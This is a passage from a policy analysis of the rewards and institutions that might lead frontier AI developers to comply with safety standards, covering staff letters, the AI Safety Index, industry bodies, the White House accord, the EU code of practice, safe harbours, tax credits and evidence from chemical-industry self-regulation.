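The largest letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, came out on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. A few days later, Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatories, 394 of whom worked at OpenAI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing frontier development. They did not ask any company to slow down yet, and nobody threatened to resign. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause,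 not a pause itself.

The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and OpenAI endorsed the letter's aim in a company statement that appears in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. A letter puts little pressure on executives who sign it. This one is better understood as a request for the assurance that developers need about one another than as a staff threat to punish a careless employer. The accident had a more immediate effect. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that, by Altman's account, the break-in forced OpenAI to pause its model training.

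Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI had brought in. OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

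The researchers gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, deny leaking to the press and say they believed their outside contacts were within their jobs:

- **Korbak** said OpenAI told him in person, but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which he described as his job.
- **Wang** had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. Wang then opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it to the executive within minutes.
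- **Balesni** was working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable to human monitors. The letter says senior people at OpenAI supported this work, and that Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

OpenAI has not published its evidence, and the three have an obvious interest in an innocent explanation, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. This weakens recruitment as a reward, because a candidate who wants to avoid careless employers does not know whether to count the dismissals against OpenAI.

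The episode could also make breaches harder to find. If the remaining staff are unsure what they may tell an evaluator, they are likely to say less, even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three dismissals. Korbak and colleagues therefore asked the company to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. They also asked it to keep its promise to give independent evaluators employee-like access. Wang urged employees to "take a stand", but the letter did not ask anyone to resign.

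### What customers did during the Pentagon dispute

Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons seemed popular with consumers. Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American store within two days of President Trump's order that federal agencies stop using it. Anthropic said its paying subscribers had more than doubled since the start of the year.

Part of that growth came before the dispute. Claude had climbed the download chart earlier in February, after Anthropic advertised during the Super Bowl. The dispute then put the company in the news every day, which would have brought in curious people whatever they thought of its position. Others may have wanted to support a company that had defied the president.

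Another decision Anthropic made in the same month makes it look less likely that safety attracted these customers. The company weakened its pledge to pause development, which had far more to do with frontier safety than the Pentagon's contract terms did, and customers still arrived in large numbers. They may have cared about surveillance and weapons, but they were not rewarding compliance with a safety standard.

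Individual customers also provide only a small part of Anthropic's income. If businesses accounted for about 80 per cent of its $47 billion annualised revenue in May, everyone else accounted for roughly $9 billion. The dispute may have had the opposite effect on business customers. Nolan reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the dispute could make customers delay or abandon purchases, or demand extra protection in their contracts. Business sales still grew quickly, but demand for Claude was so strong early in the year that Anthropic had to limit its use. That growth could have hidden a gain or a loss from the dispute.

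Safety has both failed and succeeded as a selling point for cars. Arbel recounts that Ford sold seat belts as a $9 extra in 1956 and gained no advantage over Chevrolet. Three years later Volvo made the three-point belt standard and let competitors copy it, and Volvo later became one of the world's best-known car brands. But a seat belt protects its buyer, whereas a business that pays more for a careful developer's model gets only a tiny share of the benefit from reduced catastrophic risk.

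Arbel proposes a tax credit, possibly at 10 per cent, for customers who use AI systems with a safety certificate. If a developer had $20 billion a year of eligible sales, the credit would be worth $2 billion a year to its customers. The developer would gain less than that through higher prices or extra sales, but probably far more than it gains from customers' interest in safety alone. The credit could also influence foreign developers that sell in the United States. However, taxpayers would pay for the credit on every compliant developer's sales, and if the certificate did not cover the expensive parts of the standard, developers could skip those parts and still benefit.

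### How the AI Safety Index grades developers

Published ratings could help staff and customers compare developers on safety. The best known is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published about twice a year by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology. The summer edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to whistleblower protection. The institute gathers public documents, news reports and companies' answers to a questionnaire. Seven outside experts then read the evidence in the areas they know and give each company a letter grade in each.

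Each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averages the experts' grades within each area, then averages the six areas to get an overall score on a scale where 4.0 is an A and 0 is an F.

| Developer | Overall | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | 2.66 (C+) | B+ | D+ |
| **OpenAI** | 2.28 (C) | B− | D+ |
| **Google DeepMind** | 2.01 (C) | B− | D |
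| **Meta** | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | F |
| **Z.ai** | 0.88 (D−) | D | F |
| **Alibaba Cloud** | 0.87 (D−) | D | F |
| **xAI** | 0.65 (F) | D | F |
| **DeepSeek** | 0.47 (F) | D− | F |
| **Mistral** | 0.33 (F) | D− | F |

The grades measure companies against a fixed standard instead of ranking them, so all nine could in principle earn an A. This avoids the problem with a title for the safest developer, which only one company can hold. But the six areas count equally, so a company raises its overall score by about 0.17 points for each full grade it gains in any of them. OpenAI would benefit as much from moving from B− to A− for information sharing as from moving from D+ to C+ for existential safety, which covers its plans for controlling systems more capable than people. Publishing more documents is usually much easier than improving those plans.

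The institute cannot see some of the most important practices. It does not assess how much companies spend on protecting their model weights, because they rarely disclose it, and it has to assume that their official reports are true. Its assessment of current harms relies partly on safety benchmarks, and Arbel notes that scores on many of these rise as models become more capable, whether or not anyone has worked on safety.

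There is little sign that the index has changed what developers do. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a fuller safety framework, but Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI also published or updated theirs as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe, so the deadlines are the simpler explanation. xAI did not return the questionnaire this time and fell from a D to an F, so the earlier grade evidently did not persuade it to cooperate.

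Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic still kept its first place and its C+ grade. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with the retreat, but criticism of all the leading developers gives no single one a reason to keep its pledge.

The index could still be useful to someone who can withhold a benefit. For example, a large customer or lender could refuse to deal with any developer graded below a C for safety frameworks. Developers would then have more reason to care about the grade, but also more reason to write documents that please the graders.

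### Awards and recognition schemes

Governments have tried to encourage good management with honours. The US Malcolm Baldrige National Quality Award, created in 1987, has no cash prize. Arbel cites an analysis that put its benefits at about 820 times its costs, mostly because companies improved their processes while competing for it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which runs the award, commissioned the analysis. The ratio compares benefits that applicants reported with the small cost of running the programme, so it is a poor guide to how much the award changed any one company. Companies that apply may also have been improving already.

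The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) runs a similar scheme for workplace safety, the Voluntary Protection Programs. Workplaces that qualify can fly a special flag and appear on OSHA's website. Arbel reports that their injury rates are about 50 per cent below the average for their industries, and attributes this to the visible honours.

This comparison has a serious selection problem, because OSHA generally admits only workplaces whose injury rates are already below average. Suppose half the factories in an industry have 2 injuries a year per 100 workers and the other half have 6, for an average of 4. If only the safer half can join, members will have 50 per cent fewer injuries than average even if the scheme has no effect. A fairer test would follow the same factories before and after they joined, and compare them with similar factories that joined later. Members are also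 exempt from OSHA's routine inspections, so even a real improvement would not prove that the flag caused it.

Arbel proposes a presidential medal for perhaps three organisations a year that make breakthroughs in AI safety research, on condition that they publish some of their practices or tools. Arbel thinks prestige is hard to fake. That is fair for research that other scientists can test, but less so for careful conduct inside a company, because the judges would depend largely on what the company told them. A medal would also give developers no reason to delay a dangerous model if they never expected to win.

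## Industry bodies, accords and lighter legal treatment

Membership in an industry body can also signal that a developer is careful, and unlike an award given to only a few companies, it is open to every company that qualifies. It works as a selective incentive only if members get something that outsiders do not and a careless member can lose it. Only a legislature can grant some larger benefits, such as protection from lawsuits, relief from state laws and tax credits.

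### What members of the Frontier Model Forum get

In 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that works on AI safety and security. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. In June 2026, the forum's director still listed the same six members in testimony to Congress (Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers are not members.

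To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must be able to build or deploy frontier models at scale. The forum's *Our mission* page defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, so a developer can qualify if it is less than a year behind the leaders. According to the *Membership* page, the company must also acknowledge publicly that frontier models pose risks, publish guidelines for managing them, support outside evaluations, and commit to funding the forum for at least three years. It must have safety reviews that "may lead to the delay or suspension" of a release, but it could meet this criterion even if its reviews have never delayed one.

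The main benefit reserved for members of the Frontier Model Forum is information. Under a March 2025 agreement, they tell one another about weaknesses in their models, attempts to steal or manipulate those models, and dangerous new capabilities. The Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, safety protocols and collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. When one member discovers a weakness, its rivals can therefore fix it before anyone exploits it.

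The forum could easily refuse this information to a careless developer, but that would be unwise because the developer's models would become easier to misuse, which would harm the public. The forum plans instead to try sharing information with frontier companies that are not members. This is good for safety, but it makes membership less valuable as a reward. The forum would do better to withhold a seat on the board, a part in writing its guidance, and the use of its name, since losing those would hurt only the developer.

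The Frontier Model Forum's membership criteria and its description of its governance include no procedure for expelling a member. The board consists of one employee from each member, according to the forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), so employees of a company's competitors would decide whether to expel it, which could raise antitrust questions.

The forum is also much smaller than INPO, the nuclear industry's inspection body. The forum's revenue was $3 million in its 2025 financial year, or about $500,000 per member, while INPO's budget was $99 million in 2010. The forum convenes experts, publishes guidance and manages a fund for safety research, but its annual report describes no inspections of members. Without inspections or expulsion, a careless member is hardly more likely to lose its membership than a careful one, so the gap between p and q in the compliance condition is close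 to zero.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch where the others agreed the accord, but their companies did not sign. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg was the accord's main author, according to press reports summarised in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026).

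*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) details the accord's four commitments. The accord gave no dates, but on 3 December the White House announced deadlines it had agreed with the companies.

| Commitment | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026, and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
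| An internal team that checks whether the controls work | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent board committee that receives reports and ensures that the company fixes problems | Aim to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

These deadlines make it easy to check whether a company has hired an auditor, but they specify little about what the auditor must do. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The minimum standards are also internal, so an auditor could find a company fully compliant with a weak standard of its own.

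The accord has no entry test, no penalties and no way to expel a signatory, though Trump called it "morally binding". It also does not guarantee signatories anything in return, but they might still benefit. They agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so they will have more influence over those standards than companies that stayed out. They may also persuade the government that new laws are unnecessary. But Microsoft and Amazon would benefit from that just as much, so avoiding regulation is a collective good and gives no company a reason to sign.

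The third possible benefit, the administration's goodwill, is easier to withhold. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon before it excluded Anthropic, is a vice chair of the task force that agreed on the deadlines. A developer might reasonably sign to avoid similar treatment. But the administration has not said what signatories must do to keep its goodwill, and it could withdraw that goodwill over an unrelated dispute. A developer that expects this has little reason to do more than sign.

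The accord could become more effective if Congress turned it into law, which its text mentions as a possibility. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were already "accepting responsibility" for safety.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning an industry body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release and reporting incidents, and would certify auditors. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the body is modeled on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms on the industry's behalf. The companies had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed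 to win enough support within the administration.

The new authority's lack of federal backing is a serious weakness. A developer that left it, or never joined, could go on releasing models as before. By contrast, US law generally requires brokerages that deal with the public to belong to FINRA, so a firm that FINRA expels has to give up that business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises FINRA and can overturn its decisions.

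### What a signature on the EU code is worth

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to meet binding duties under the AI Act. The Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to document them and have a policy for respecting copyright. Those with the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents. The code, which the European Commission published in July 2025, has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Brundage cites the EU as an example of how the parts of AI governance fit together, with the code setting the standard and fines coming from the Act.

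Any provider of a general-purpose model can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, and the Commission has said it will focus on whether they follow the code. Providers that don't sign must show compliance another way and can expect more requests for information. Under the Act, the Commission must also take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. If a signatory ignores the code, the Commission can stop accepting its signature as evidence of compliance without having to expel it.

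Most leading developers signed by August 2025. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in another way that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Companies have made quite different choices about the three arrangements:

| Developer | Frontier Model Forum | White House accord | EU code, August 2025 |
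|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | Member | Signed | Signed |
| **Google** | Member | Signed | Signed |
| **OpenAI** | Member | Signed | Signed |
| **Amazon** | Member | Did not sign | Signed |
| **Microsoft** | Member | Did not sign | Signed |
| **Meta** | Member | Signed | Refused |
| **xAI** | Not a member | Signed | Signed one chapter |

The three developers that joined all of these industry bodies and accords also received the three highest overall grades in the AI Safety Index. Membership may have made them more careful, but it is at least as likely that companies with stronger safety programmes find it easier to join.

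The Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate a model, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

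These powers made a signature more valuable, because lenient treatment matters only to a company that could otherwise face a penalty. But signing is probably a much weaker incentive than the threat of the fine. A developer with a turnover of €50 billion could face a fine of up to €1.5 billion. If it sees a 10 per cent chance of the maximum fine in a given year, and expects a signature to reduce any fine by a third, signing is worth €50 million a year. If ignoring the Act would raise that chance to 60 per cent, the fine makes obeying worth €750 million to the developer, whether or not it signs.

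A small benefit may be enough to persuade companies to sign, since most of the code's measures are already compulsory and signing adds little to the cost. Meta's refusal suggests the benefit was not enough for every company, at least before the Commission could issue fines.

### Safe harbours and private regulators

Safe harbours from liability vary in strength. The strongest kind prevents certain lawsuits. Ohio chose a weaker kind in 2018, when it gave businesses that had followed a recognised cybersecurity framework a defence against some claims over stolen data. Connecticut's 2021 law is weaker still because it protects such businesses only from punitive damages, so victims can still recover their losses.

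The value of a safe harbour depends on how much the developer expects to pay without it. A developer that sees a 5 per cent chance each year of owing $10 billion has an expected liability of $500 million a year. A safe harbour that halves this is worth $250 million. With p at 0.8 and q at 0.1, the incentive to comply is $175 million, while compliance cost $1.3 billion in the earlier example. As with insurance, the reward is worth more where courts hold developers responsible for more of the harm they cause.

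Ohio's approach has an advantage over rewards that depend on routine inspection. A business needs the defence only after something has gone wrong, and must then prove in court that it was following the framework. The victims' lawyers can demand internal documents and have a strong incentive to look for evidence that it wasn't. If the law instead protected any developer that held a certificate, the lawyers would find it harder to challenge a careless inspector's mistake.

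The main objection to safe harbours is that legislatures may ask too little of developers in return for protection. For example, the RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from civil lawsuits over errors their AI makes when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use it. In return, developers would have to publish documents describing the model, its known limitations and the instructions that shape its behaviour. The protection would not cover recklessness or deliberate misconduct. Publishing these documents is useful, but it costs far less than testing a model thoroughly, and a developer could disclose a serious weakness without fixing it.

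A demanding standard reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Once a developer has met the standard, it has less reason to take further precautions, even cheap ones that its engineers know would help. The standard may also go out of date within months as models improve. A safe harbour costs the government almost nothing, but people harmed by an AI system may lose their compensation.

Dean Ball, who later worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, suggested a way to keep the standard up to date in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The scheme would work as follows:

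1. A government body licenses private organisations that have technical expertise and are independent of the AI industry.
2. Each organisation publishes safety and security standards, and a developer can choose to seek its certification.
3. The organisation audits certified developers every year.
4. Certified developers are not liable for harm that other people cause by misusing their models, unless the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
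5. The organisation can withdraw a developer's certificate, and the government can withdraw the organisation's licence if it ignores breaches.

Ball's scheme therefore provides for expulsion at two levels, which the Frontier Model Forum and the White House accord lack. Its weakness is that developers choose their own regulator. A regulator that relies on developers for income has a reason to attract them with lax standards, much as credit rating agencies gave high ratings to risky mortgage investments before the 2008 financial crisis. The threat of losing its licence should discourage this, but only if the government can tell which regulators are lenient. The government might not find out until after an accident, when the developer would already have its protection. It could reduce this risk by setting a minimum standard or by assigning each developer to a regulator.

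California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have put a similar idea into law. The state's attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI models, and a certificate would have helped a developer defend itself against claims for injury or property damage. The bill stalled in the Senate's appropriations committee that May. By November 2026 the state government was considering much stricter measures. A report commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom called for independent monitors inside AI companies, and state powers to order emergency shutdowns and "cap" the use of AI to build better AI. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, report that Newsom's elected successor, Xavier Becerra, promised to start work on the recommendations with the legislature in January.

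### Relief from state laws

Developers would like a single federal law to replace the growing number of state laws on AI. Congress could offer this relief, known as pre-emption, in exchange for a federal safety standard. Several proposals in 2026 dealt with the question, but none had become law by late November:

| Proposal | Safety requirements | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|
| **Great American AI Act**, a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, June | Audits of the leading developers twice a year | Suspends state laws on AI development for three years |
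| **Senate draft**, September | A duty of care, and a federal power to block unsafe models | Overrides state AI laws |
| **FRONTIER Act**, revised by Trahan in November | Rules that cover catastrophic risk, including from AI that improves itself | Sets a federal minimum |

House Democrats rejected the June draft within hours, and labour unions and consumer groups also opposed it (Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026)). A safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) described a Senate plan that would require more of developers but still override state law. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, numbered H.R. 9925 when she first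 introduced it, appears to offer developers less relief, since a federal minimum normally leaves states free to demand more. Hashim and colleagues thought that both this bill and the SAFE AI Act, another House bill whose sponsors previewed it in the same week, had some chance of passing.

Pre-emption of this kind is not a selective incentive, even if it is part of a bargain over safety, because Congress suspends the state law for every developer. A developer that breaches the federal standard may have to pay a fine, but it keeps the relief from state law, so the relief gives it no reason to comply. Congress could refuse to renew a three-year suspension if the industry behaved badly, but careful developers would lose the benefit along with careless ones.

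Congress could make the relief selective by overriding state law only for developers that had passed a recent federal audit. Any developer that failed or refused the audit would have to follow every state's laws. American banks already have a comparable choice, because they can accept federal supervision under a national charter and be exempt from some state laws that apply to other banks.

Suppose following state laws costs a developer $300 million a year more than following the federal standard alone. With p at 0.8 and q at 0.1, the conditional exemption would provide an incentive of $210 million a year. The benefit could grow to billions of dollars if California limited how much computing power developers can use for research, but a developer would then value the exemption mainly as a way to escape a rule that slowed it down. Exemptions from more protective state laws are worth more to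 developers, but granting them also takes more protection away from the public. The exchange improves safety only if the federal standard reduces the danger by more than the state laws it replaces.

### Tax credits and market guarantees

Arbel prefers rewards that do not remove any legal protection, partly because politicians who oppose regulation are more likely to accept them. Alongside tax credits for customers, Arbel and the tax expert Mirit Eyal propose a credit for developers that spend on safety research. They model it on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which encouraged companies to develop treatments for rare diseases. Regulators have since approved hundreds of such drugs. The drug companies already had plenty of money, so Arbel thinks the credit worked by changing how they spent their money.

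The comparison probably overstates the effect of tax credits, because the Orphan Drug Act also gave successful companies seven years without competition for the approved use of a drug. A credit alone would reduce the cost of following a safety standard only slightly. In the earlier example, the developer spent $0.4 billion on testing and security and lost $1.2 billion in profit through delay, but gained $0.3 billion from its own lower accident risk, so compliance cost it a net $1.3 billion. A 20 per cent credit on the testing and security would save it $80 million, reducing the net cost to $1.22 billion, but would not offset any of the lost profit.

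The most serious objection to the credit is that developers would relabel ordinary research as safety work. The two are hard to separate, because making a model more reliable can make it both safer and more useful. Arbel accepts that the concern is real and points to the checks and audits in the proposal made with Eyal, but thinks few developers would try this. They already have reason to spend as much as they usefully can on making models more capable, so it would be irrational to devise an elaborate scheme to divert a modest subsidy into the same work, especially when exposure would damage their reputation.

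This answers the fear that the government would pay for faster AI development, but not the fear that it would pay for nothing, because a developer can relabel research without diverting any money. Suppose a developer spends $200 million on safety research and another $800 million on making its products more reliable. By describing all of this as safety research in its accounts, it could raise a 20 per cent credit from $40 million to $200 million without changing its engineers' work. In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (2021), Chen, Liu, Suárez Serrato and Xu studied a tax cut for companies that spent enough on research, and estimated that about a quarter of the research spending those companies reported was relabelled.

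A narrower credit would be harder to abuse. It could cover only activities that have little commercial value and leave a clear record, such as paying independent evaluators or publishing safety techniques that rivals can use. The government would then support less research, but could be more confident that it was paying for work that companies would not have done anyway.

Arbel also proposes an AI Safety Charter for developers that lead in safety. They would receive priority in government purchasing, faster security clearances, simpler regulatory procedures and access to government datasets. Faster clearances could be a useful reward, since Anthropic's took 18 months and only the government can grant them. Arbel does not explain how a developer would lose its place in the charter. Without regular renewal, the charter would reward past conduct and give developers little reason to stay careful.

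The charter is one of the measures that Arbel calls market guarantees, which are meant to stop competitors from copying a safety discovery for free. One suggestion is to let developers patent safety techniques but require them to license the patents to everyone on fair terms, for modest royalties. Collecting those royalties might be difficult, because a developer can rarely tell how a competitor trained its model. The royalties would also make safety slightly more expensive for other developers.

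Another precedent is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines faster. In July 2020 the government agreed to pay Pfizer and BioNTech $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if their vaccine proved successful. The government could similarly promise to buy a fixed amount of AI services from any developer whose model passes a published safety test. The promise would encourage developers to build a model that passes, and the government would pay nothing if they all failed. But the developer would earn the money by selling a model, so the promise could not reward a company for deciding its model was too dangerous to release.

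## How to check that rewarded compliance is real

Symbolic compliance means meeting a standard on paper without changing conduct, as when a company relabels ordinary research to collect a tax credit. A developer could collect most other rewards the same way.

Symbolic compliance has several causes. Whoever gives the reward usually relies on a certificate or a published document, so a developer can get the reward without changing its conduct. The developer often chooses and pays the auditor who issues the certificate. Over time, standards also come to favour steps that are easy to measure, such as writing a risk report, rather than more important ones, such as holding back a model when the report's findings are bad.

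### Why organisations separate rules from practice

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, explained why this happens even among people who mean well. They distinguished an organisation's formal structure (its departments, policies and stated goals) from the work its staff do each day. Organisations often adopt a structure because the public, the courts or the professions expect it. Doing so brings them money and legitimacy even if it does not improve the work.

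General rules also fit many cases badly. An organisation would get less done if it enforced every rule, but would lose support if it openly dropped the rules. Meyer and Rowan thought organisations escape this dilemma by "decoupling", which means keeping the formal structure while letting staff work as circumstances require. Managers protect this arrangement by setting vague goals and avoiding inspections that would expose the gap between the rules and the work. In one of the paper's examples, hospitals try to ignore figures on how many patients they cure.

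Outsiders help organizations appear compliant. Accrediting agencies, boards and government departments often accept credentials at face value because that is easier and more predictable than inspecting. A cloud company that wants to keep a developer as a customer, or an agency that wants to keep using the developer's model, has a similar reason not to look closely.

In this account, nobody has to be lying, since a developer's safety staff could write a sincere policy while its product managers set release dates without consulting it. Meyer and Rowan supported their theory with illustrations rather than measurements, but it predicts that the problem should be worst in organisations whose output is hard to judge. A frontier developer's safety work is hard to judge because, when a model has caused no disaster, the model may have been safe or the developer may just have been lucky.

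### When pretending pays better than complying

The compliance condition compares complying with openly breaking the standard. A developer that pretends pays k for paperwork and whatever else keeps up the appearance. It loses the benefit only if someone sees through the pretence, which happens with probability d. On average it keeps (1 − d)·S − k, while a developer that really complies keeps (1 − q)·S − C. Real compliance is therefore the better choice when

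(d − q)·S ≥ C − k.

In the earlier example, S was $2 billion, C was $1.3 billion and q was 0.1. If pretending costs $0.05 billion, the left side must be at least $1.25 billion, so d must be at least 0.725.

The withholding party must catch pretended compliance as well as open breaches. Suppose it catches 80 per cent of open breaches but only 40 per cent of pretences. The developer can then expect $0.4 billion from an open breach, $0.5 billion from complying and $1.15 billion from pretending. A reward that looked large enough when p was 0.8 would mostly lead developers to fake compliance on paper.

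Doubling the reward to $4 billion would lower the necessary d to about 0.41, but it would also make elaborate pretence more worthwhile. Two other changes may be cheaper. Auditors could confirm that the developer spent $0.4 billion on testing and security. The developer could then fake only its willingness to delay a release. Alternatively, a developer caught pretending could owe a penalty on top of losing the benefit, as US fraud law already provides for false claims to the government.

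| Change to the scheme | Lowest d at which complying pays |
|---|---|
| None | 0.725 |
| Auditors confirm the spending, which raises k to $0.45 billion | 0.525 |
| Pretenders who are caught pay a further $1 billion | 0.483 |
| Both | 0.35 |

These figures assume that no honest developer is ever penalized, and they leave out any safety a pretender gains from the tests it really runs.

### What happened when chemical companies checked themselves

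A gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984 and damaged the reputation of chemical companies everywhere. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. In 1989 the main US trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. It had ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices.

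The codes required companies to have certain processes but set no targets for results. One required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases". King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, pointed out that a company could satisfy this by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress every year, and the chief executive signed the result. The association did not require outside checks and had never expelled a member for falling short.

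King and Lenox tracked 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions reports that plants must file with the federal government. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was and compared each plant with others of its size in the same line of business. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members of the programme. After it began, members improved more slowly than non-members.

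The slower improvement is the less certain of these findings. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, partly because few companies joined or left after 1990. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully. The safer conclusion is that joining did not make companies improve faster. Yet the industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, so a typical member could truthfully advertise a large improvement that the programme had not caused.

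Later researchers tried harder to account for differences between companies that join and those that don't. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) used data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent relative to comparable plants outside the programme.

The same economists also found the best evidence for the programme. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), they estimated that it prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a 69 per cent reduction. A different statistical method gave an estimate of only 0.66 accidents, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

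Both results may be right. An accident can destroy a company's own plant and bring it bad publicity, whereas routine emissions mostly harm other people and attract less notice. Members would have wanted to prevent accidents anyway, and the programme could have helped them learn how. If so, a shared standard for AI might do more to prevent failures that drive away a developer's customers than to reduce risks that fall mainly on the public.

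In response to King and Lenox's research, the industry said it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme with third-party verification (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). From 2005, the trade association required members to obtain outside certification.

Certification seems to have made little difference. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared 821 plants inside and outside the programme between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, examined 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents. Such noisy data could still hide a modest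 benefit, but confirming that a company has a management system does not necessarily confirm that it pollutes less.

### A management standard with better results

ISO 14001 is an international standard for managing a site's effects on the environment. To earn the certificate, a site must write an environmental policy, set targets, train its staff and pass an outside audit. Like Responsible Care, the standard doesn't limit how much a site may emit.

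Even so, ISO 14001 has a better record. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, analysed about 3,700 US facilities and found that joining ISO 14001 improved their compliance with government regulations. In a later book, *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, Prakash and Potoski reported that members also pollute less on average. They described the programme as a club whose members share a good reputation, a selective incentive that a company could not earn by taking the same steps alone.

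ISO 14001 required outside audits from the start, but audits are probably not the whole explanation, since they later made little difference to Responsible Care. ISO 14001 also commits a site to obeying environmental law, which government inspectors checked independently. A site that let its system lapse therefore risked a fine as well as the loss of its certificate. A private certificate for AI developers might similarly work better in the European Union, where regulators can fine them, than in a country where regulators cannot.

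In all these American studies, companies chose whether to join, and statistical adjustments can only partly remove the differences between those that did and those that didn't.

### The experiment that changed who paid the auditor

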